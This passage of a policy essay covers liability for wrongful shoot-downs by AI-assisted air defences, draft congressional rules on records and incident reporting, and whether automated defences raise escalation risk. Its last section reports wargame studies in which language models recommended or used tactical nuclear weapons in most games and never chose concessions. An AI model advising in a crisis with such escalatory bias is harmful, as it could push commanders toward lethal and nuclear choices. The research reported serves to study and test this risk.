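An integrator that builds a system to the Army's detailed requirements may well satisfy these conditions. A developer that sells a general model is less likely to, because the government may specify how fast the model must answer and how securely it must run, but not the billions of numerical settings that determine whether it recognises a helicopter. The court in *Boyle* said the defence would not cover a feature of a stock helicopter that an official had ordered by model number, and a standard AI model that an integrator licenses by name looks very similar.

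The developer's best defence would be that the government had tested that version, learned how it behaved and accepted it. Courts have sometimes treated a serious government review as approval of a design, though a rubber stamp is not enough. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before use, according to Lin's August judgment. Such testing might help a developer make this argument, but only if it covered how the model identifies aircraft and not just whether it can summarise documents.

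The duty to warn could decide the helicopter case. The developer told the integrator about the model's weakness, but neither company told the government. If the government did not already know, both could lose the defence. The rule gives companies a good reason to disclose dangers they have found but a weaker reason to look for others, because it covers only dangers they actually know about.

The second shield extends the combatant-activities exception to contractors, as *Koohi* did. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the D.C. Circuit used a similar rule to dismiss claims by Iraqis against contractors at Abu Ghraib. It held that the military's control over the operation was enough to bar the claims, even though it had not approved the abuse. This shield does not require precise specifications, so it could protect a developer that fails the *Boyle* test.

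How far contractors are protected from such lawsuits depends on *Hencely v. Fluor*, which the Supreme Court heard in November 2025. A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued a contractor for failing to supervise the bomber, who worked there. The question was whether the protection covers a contractor that broke the military's instructions. An integrator that installed a version of the model the military had not approved would be in much the same position.

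The outcome depends heavily on where the helicopter falls. At a base abroad during hostilities, a claim against the US government would almost certainly fail, because the law excludes claims arising from combat or from injuries in foreign countries. The companies would rely on *Koohi* and *Saleh*. The families might receive a condolence payment, which the military can make without admitting fault.

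If the same accident happened in Texas in peacetime, the exception for combat in time of war should not apply, and the families could sue the government for negligence. But the government would still be immune for policy decisions, which could include choosing the weapon and deciding how much to test it. The families' best claim would probably be that the operator or commander broke a specific rule. The Treasury would pay any damages, but the lawsuit would focus on the conduct of the people nearest the weapon, as Elish predicts. If the dead were soldiers on duty, their families could not sue the government, under a Supreme Court rule from 1950.

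The companies in Texas would have to rely mainly on *Boyle*, so the developer would have more reason to worry about liability there than at a foreign base. It could ask for protection in advance. A 1958 law lets the government promise to reimburse contractors for unusually hazardous risks, and an integrator can agree to cover its supplier's losses. Victims could still win compensation under either arrangement, but the developer would have less financial reason to prevent an accident.

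### What Congress may require

None of these rules works well if investigators cannot find out why a system fired. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved requirements for records and oversight in the annual defence authorization bill. The vote on the bill was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

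As Liang describes the bill, the Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic that autonomous weapons use to select targets. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or stop it. The bill would write the existing senior review into law, add criteria for testing, and create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its sponsors evidently think more automation and more oversight are compatible.

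The repository could have prevented the helicopter from being shot down, because the earlier operator's note would have gone to people who could compare it with reports from other bases and ask the developer about the model. After the shoot-down, the records would help by showing which version of the model was running, what label it gave and what the operator could see.

The testing rules may be harder to carry out. The committee gave a large role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which must check that weapons work in realistic conditions. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

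The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), shows how such rules might apply to air defence. It would require records of what operators did and how the weapon chose its targets. The repository would include cases where a system selected the wrong target but did not fire, and operators could report problems without fear of reprisal.

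Kelly's bill also contains generous exceptions. The design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and a weapon needs a means of intervention only "when appropriate given system design". The head of operational testing would have to certify only weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision, which arguably excludes the system that shot down the helicopter. Under a final clause, nothing in the bill prohibits supervised autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats, but the clause does not exempt those weapons from the record-keeping requirements.

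The Kelly bill's definition of "ultimate human responsibility" is more worrying. It covers the ability of "a human commander or operator" to understand the weapon, supervise it and keep its use lawful, but leaves out approving officials, integrators and developers. An investigator who relied on it could easily conclude that the sergeant who had seven seconds to act was the person responsible. Good records would offer some protection by showing how little the sergeant could have known.

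The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the cyber and AI provisions in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create an incident-reporting programme for all military AI. The programme would cover near misses, give investigators access to logs, and protect people who report in good faith, including employees of subcontractors. An engineer at the AI developer could therefore report the helicopter problem directly to the Pentagon. Congress would receive an unclassified summary each year until 2031. The draft would also order a revision of Directive 3000.09 to cover software that only recommends engagements.

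Another part of the House bill would encourage more automation. A May draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Army 180 days to set standards for counter-drone weapons that protect its ground vehicles. The weapons would have to work together, pass targets from one vehicle to another, and be able to stop drones "with minimal operator intervention." The draft doesn't limit how often they may misidentify an aircraft or require them to keep records, though the Army could add such requirements itself.

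Section 113 of the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps this provision, or at least its title, from the May draft. The first two parts of the negotiated text, on buying and developing weapons, do not contain the Senate committee's rules on records, intervention and incidents. Negotiators may have kept them in a later part, since both chambers had put such rules much later in their bills. For example, the requirements for human oversight of force are in section 1653 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

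The "test and evaluation repository" created by Section 217 of the negotiated text is probably a different thing, since a section with the same title in the House draft describes a catalogue of places where the military can test equipment. Section 225 would set up corridors for testing small drones and related equipment. In the House version, these corridors would be in American airspace and would also be used to test lasers and jammers against drones. Those tests could help to find dangers to civilian aircraft before a weapon reaches a base.

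The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. A Senate vote to begin debate on the committee's bill failed that month, receiving 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), when it needed 60. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page negotiated text, which the House Rules Committee planned to consider the next day. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the two chambers still seemed to differ on how to proceed, because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded after 11 December.

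## Whether automated defences raise or lower the risk of escalation

The incident reports that Congress may require would help engineers learn from a wrongful shoot-down, but the other side may retaliate long before anyone reads them. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side sees as crossing an important threshold. Bombing a city for the first time is escalation, but firing more shells at the same trenches usually isn't. Thresholds are a matter of perception, so one side can cross the other's without noticing.

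Strategists distinguish three kinds of escalation:

- **Deliberate:** A government knows that it is crossing a threshold and expects to gain from it. In 1917 Germany let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction because it hoped to strangle the British economy.
- **Inadvertent:** A government means to take an action but does not realise how the other side will see it. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced through North Korea after their leaders had dismissed the risk that China would intervene, and China sent in its army.
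- **Accidental:** Nobody intended the action at all. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Automated defences could contribute to deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. A government that feels safe behind them may choose to attack, its rival may see a routine interception as a provocation, or the software may fire at an airliner by mistake. Threats of retaliation, which can deter a deliberate attack, do not prevent such mistakes.

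### When only a machine is lost

Air defences may calm a crisis if they destroy machines instead of killing people. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States replied with a cyberattack instead of a military strike. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) argues that the incident did not lead to a wider war because the drone had no crew.

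That is probably right, but the United States came close to striking Iran. Trump said he called off the air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after he asked a general how many people would die and was told about 150. He thought that was disproportionate to the loss of a drone. If he had asked a little later, people might now cite the incident as proof that shooting down drones starts wars.

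In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with this contrast and then tests it under more controlled conditions.

In one experiment, 28 people with military experience worked in seven teams, each playing an American planning staff. All read about the same crisis between two invented countries, in which a missile destroys an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and three were told that it carried four people, all of whom died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response. All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did.

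The result is unlikely to be chance, even with only seven games. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew. But the players were planners, and a president also has to consider voters. Restraint after one loss may also not last. One of the teams that lost a drone threatened strikes if it lost another, and planned to escort later drones with fighter jets, which would have put pilots within range of the same missiles.

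Drones may also make confrontations more common. Lin-Greenberg, in a February 2026 talk that Vercesi reported in *The Remote Revolution*, described a moral hazard in which leaders take more risks with aircraft when no crew can die. Defenders may be less cautious too. C4ISRNET cites a CNAS wargame in which states "did not hesitate" to shoot down drones that entered their territory or posed an obvious threat.

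For a base under drone attack, this evidence is mostly reassuring, because the attacker loses only machines. But that is true only if the defence identifies its targets correctly. Iran shot down flight 752 by mistake hours after firing missiles at American forces, and most of the dead were Iranians and Canadians. If most had been Americans, the Iranian and American governments would have found it much harder to avoid further escalation.

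### Iron Dome and the wars in Gaza

A defence that protects a population may also allow its leaders to wait. *No, the Iron Dome Doesn't Make Israel More Aggressive* (Mandel, 2026) argues that Israel's campaigns in Gaza prove this. In 2008, before Iron Dome existed, militants fired more than 2,000 rockets, and Israel eventually invaded. In 2012, with Iron Dome in service, Israel kept to air strikes while negotiators arranged a ceasefire.

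| Campaign | Iron Dome in service | Length | Ground invasion | Palestinians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | No | 3 weeks | Yes | about 1,400 |
| November 2012 | Yes | 8 days | No | about 170 |
| July and August 2014 | Yes | 7 weeks | Yes | about 2,250 |
| May 2021 | Yes | 11 days | No | about 260 |

The death tolls, which are United Nations figures, are much higher when Israel invades. If Iron Dome did prevent an invasion in 2012, it probably saved many more Palestinian lives than Israeli ones.

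But Israel had other reasons to stop in 2012. Egypt's new government had influence with Hamas and brokered the ceasefire, the United States pressed for one, and Israel had an election two months later. Armstrong also estimates that Iron Dome destroyed fewer than a third of threatening rockets that year. If he is right, the system provided modest physical protection, and any calming effect came largely from leaders and the public believing that it worked better than it did.

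The 2014 war is harder for Mandel to explain. He attributes the invasion to Hamas's attack tunnels, which Iron Dome could not stop, and suggests that Hamas turned to tunnels partly because its rockets no longer worked. After that war, War on the Rocks made the more limited claim that Iron Dome had relieved pressure on Israel's leaders to go beyond destroying the tunnels. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, had promoted the system as "a direct investment in peace" because it would spare Israel from invading Gaza. In *The Almost Impenetrable Dome*, he concedes that the war made this argument less convincing.

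Critics think that a protected state has less to lose by attacking. Nathan Thrall, quoted by Mandel, argues that Iron Dome "lowers the perceived cost to Israel of escalating or extending or initiating attacks." Levy, in a Washington Post analysis quoted by The Blaze, wrote that the system reduces what Israel can expect to lose by bombing Gaza and gives it less reason to seek a political solution. Elgindy, in *No, Iron Dome doesn't save Palestinian lives*, thinks the system has probably led to Palestinian deaths by letting Israel put off a settlement indefinitely.

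Some of Israel's supporters also say that Iron Dome delays decisions. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome's success poses its own security threats*, the defence experts Nagel and Schanzer say that the sense of security it provides has made leaders indecisive about ordering a ground operation to win outright. They want a decisive victory and Elgindy wants a settlement, but all three think Iron Dome lets Israel avoid choosing. Because their aims are opposed, their agreement is better evidence than either side's claim that the system simply causes peace or war.

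Both main arguments can also be true, because a shield may make each crisis less dangerous but crises more frequent. Suppose a country without a shield has two rocket crises in a decade, each with a 50% chance of leading to a ground war. It can expect one ground war on average. If a shield cuts the chance to 25% but leaders now tolerate six crises, the country can expect 1.5 ground wars.

Attackers also adapt to defences. The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Effective Population Defense Against Ballistic Missiles* argues that rockets were meant to wear down Israel's population, and that Iron Dome reversed this so that the attackers had to seek a ceasefire. But militants also fired faster, launching about 4,500 rockets in 50 days in 2014 (90 a day) and about 4,300 in 11 days in 2021 (390 a day). The increase is consistent with an attempt to overwhelm the defence, though larger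 stockpiles and better launchers could also explain it. Van der Merwe warns in her CEPA article that if militants overwhelmed Iron Dome at the height of a battle, deaths would rise suddenly and Israel might have to send in ground forces. A country that relies on such a defence may therefore escalate abruptly when it fails.

Nobody can settle the argument from four campaigns, because each had a different trigger and no one can test how 2012 would have gone without Iron Dome. Mandel credits the system when Israel did not invade and blames tunnels when it did, so hardly any outcome could count against his view. Critics have a similar problem, because they attribute air campaigns to Iron Dome although Israel bombed and invaded Gaza before it had the system. The war that began in October 2023 is also little help, because its opening barrage of several thousand rockets covered a ground attack that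 Iron Dome could not stop. Levy's argument suggests, however, that years of tolerable rocket fire had helped Israel leave the conflict unresolved.

The dispute now affects American funding. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Democratic Socialists of America say that Iron Dome and other American-funded interceptors have "emboldened" Israel to attack at least five countries in two years. Ron Hassner, a professor of Israel studies at Berkeley, replies that a purely defensive system cannot threaten or harm anyone. He is right about interceptors, but this doesn't answer the critics, who are talking about what a protected government does with its other weapons.

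### Israel and Iran

The first direct exchange between Israel and Iran supports the view that defences lower the risk of escalation. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles in reply to an Israeli strike on its consulate compound in Damascus. Israel, the United States and their partners stopped nearly all of them, and nobody in Israel died. Within a week Israel answered with a small strike near Isfahan, and the exchange ended there. Israel would probably have responded more forcefully if a hundred missiles had landed on Tel Aviv. The defence may also have helped Iran by letting its leaders show force without causing deaths that would have led to war.

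The restraint ended in October 2024, when Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, compared with about 120 in April, and dozens got through. Israel's reply was much larger and hit air defences and missile factories. In June 2025 Israel attacked first, and Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles over 12 days. Iran fired several hundred more in the 2026 war.

Critics can argue that Israel would not have started the 2025 war with Iran without good missile defences, because it had to expect retaliation. This is plausible. Defences intercepted 86 per cent of the missiles, and the rest still killed about 30 people. Without defences, about seven times as many missiles would have got through. But Israel also had other reasons to attack. It feared Iran's nuclear programme, Israeli strikes in October 2024 had weakened Iran's air defences, and the war with Hezbollah had weakened Iran's main ally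 on Israel's border. Missile defence probably made the attack more acceptable to Israel's leaders, but no public evidence shows that they would have held back without it.

### Two automated systems reacting to each other

In Gaza and Iran, governments had hours or days to choose a response. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to each other so fast that fighting spreads before anyone can intervene.

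Suppose ships from two rival navies meet, each set to fire automatically at any incoming weapon and at whatever launched it. One ship's software wrongly classifies a drone as a missile, and the ship fires at the drone and the ship that launched it. The other ship detects the incoming fire and shoots back. If each reply takes five seconds, the ships can fire 24 replies between them in the two minutes an officer might need to contact headquarters.

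Whether this spreads depends on r, the average number of further shots each shot provokes. If r is less than 1, a single false alarm leads on average to 1/(1 − r) shots, including the first, which is two shots if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the exchange can continue until someone intervenes or the ships run out of ammunition.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation. This suggests that giving machines more autonomy may show an enemy that a state is serious, but it also removes the people who could notice that the enemy wants to stop. The researchers thought machines would probably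 be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. One wargame can show that an escalation spiral is possible, but not how likely it is. The players were imagining systems that did not yet exist, so the outcome depended partly on how the designers assumed they would behave. The finding concerns autonomous forces in general, not guns that only shoot down incoming drones.

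A purely defensive system with a short, fixed range is unlikely to start a spiral. It destroys incoming objects and hits nothing on the other side's territory, so the enemy's machines have nothing to respond to, and r is close to zero. Two airbases that each had only such systems could leave them on automatic for years without attacking each other.

Automated defences offer less protection against escalation if their interceptors can cross a border. In November 2022 a Ukrainian air defence missile fell in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. For several hours many people feared that Russia had attacked a NATO member. Governments had time to examine the evidence, which an automatic response would not have allowed.

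A defensive system can also trigger an offensive one. After Iron Dome's false alarm in March 2018, Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions. People made that decision, but if a commander had connected the alarm directly to artillery, it would have set off the attack automatically. To prevent this, a base can let its guns fire automatically at incoming drones but require a person to approve any attack on whoever launched them. Waiting for approval adds little risk, because the guns have already dealt with the immediate danger.

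Such limits can help even if a rival refuses to adopt them. Breaking Defense describes a wargame by CNAS and the Hoover Institution on encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles, in which participants concluded that safety rules were worth adopting unilaterally because they reduced the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms. An exchange continues only if both sides keep responding, so one side can stop it by making its own systems wait.

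History also gives some grounds for doubting that machines will start a large war by accident. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* points out that few conflicts have begun without leaders' authorisation. But leaders had time to intervene in most past incidents, and faster weapons could remove that time. The record is therefore most reassuring about escalation from a brief clash to a full war, which would still take hours or days and give governments a chance to stop.

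### Golden Dome and nuclear deterrence

The case for short-range defences does not extend to a national missile shield. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence for the United States, would put weapons in space. Emil Michael cited it in his dispute with Anthropic to argue for autonomy. In the podcast interview reported by SecurityWeek, he described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, in which a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at. He called an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space and aim only at an incoming weapon.

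An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States from China, so 90 seconds is only part of the flight. It could be the last moments before impact, or the time available to attack a missile while its motor is still burning, which is one reason to put interceptors in orbit. In the second case, the missile would still be over or near China, so an automatic interceptor that mistook a space launch for an attack would destroy a Chinese rocket close to Chinese territory, perhaps with astronauts aboard. Such a mistake could be far more dangerous than one near an airbase, even though there are fewer bystanders in space.

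A missile shield that works as intended can also be dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing it could strike back after an attack. Suppose a rival has 300 missiles with one warhead each, and an American shield can stop at most 27. If the rival fires everything, 273 get through and the shield makes little difference. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the missiles, only 30 remain, and the shield can stop all but three. The rival could therefore see the shield as preparation for a first strike.

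The rival could respond by doubling its force to 600 missiles, in which case 60 would survive the first strike and 33 would get past the shield. It could also add decoys or build weapons that fly around the defences. Most dangerously, it could plan to launch as soon as its radars detect an attack, before its missiles are destroyed. A false alarm might then start a nuclear war. Russia and China called the American plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. They have an interest in discouraging any American defence, but the arithmetic supports their concern.

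Supporters can answer that a limited shield would calm some crises. If North Korea launched one missile, or Russia launched one by accident, a president who could shoot it down would not have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. The same argument is made for Iron Dome on a smaller scale, and it is strongest against a small arsenal. It would be hard to convince a larger power that the shield will stay limited, since Trump has promised one that nothing can penetrate.

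In House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement (As Prepared)*, from April 2026, Representative Seth Moulton said it was technically and financially impossible to defend the whole United States against every threat. His doubts would not necessarily reassure a rival, whose planners have to allow for the possibility that American defences work better than critics expect. A defence too weak for the United States to rely on could therefore still lead its rivals to build more missiles.

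### Language models in simulated crises

A language model advising leaders in a crisis can recommend threats or a ceasefire, whereas a counter-drone classifier only identifies objects. A language model's tendency to recommend nuclear threats is therefore not evidence of whether an automatic gun will fire at a helicopter. That tendency still matters because armed forces use language models for intelligence and planning, where their output may influence what commanders think they should do.

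A 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues drew attention to the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how they had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history.

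In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

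Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program had made GPT-5.2's choice more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines were set in turns, not seconds, so GPT-5.2 was responding to the prospect of losing for good at a known point rather than reacting in haste. This limits the result's relevance to air defence. Payne also notes that games with deadlines had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

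The design of the game may explain some of the aggression. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games in which AI players handled a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the way players choose moves. This would cost little and would show whether the aggression in the earlier studies came from the models or from the rules of the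 games.

Some of the models' moves may also repeat patterns from their training texts. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on many texts about nuclear brinkmanship might reproduce it in the same way. Running the game more often would not correct this, because every copy of the model was trained on the same texts.

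The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models to choose between fixed options instead of playing long games. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied which country the model was advising and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

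The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising, and seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. That may reflect a stereotype or a reasonable judgement that a state with weak conventional forces depends more on nuclear threats, but the test cannot show which.

All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so a military could probably make its model more consistent, though its answers could still be wrong. A staff officer who asks once and receives a confident recommendation cannot know whether the model would give the same advice a minute later. A headquarters planning a response usually has the few minutes needed to ask several times, change the order of the options and consult a different model, but a crew facing a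 drone does not.
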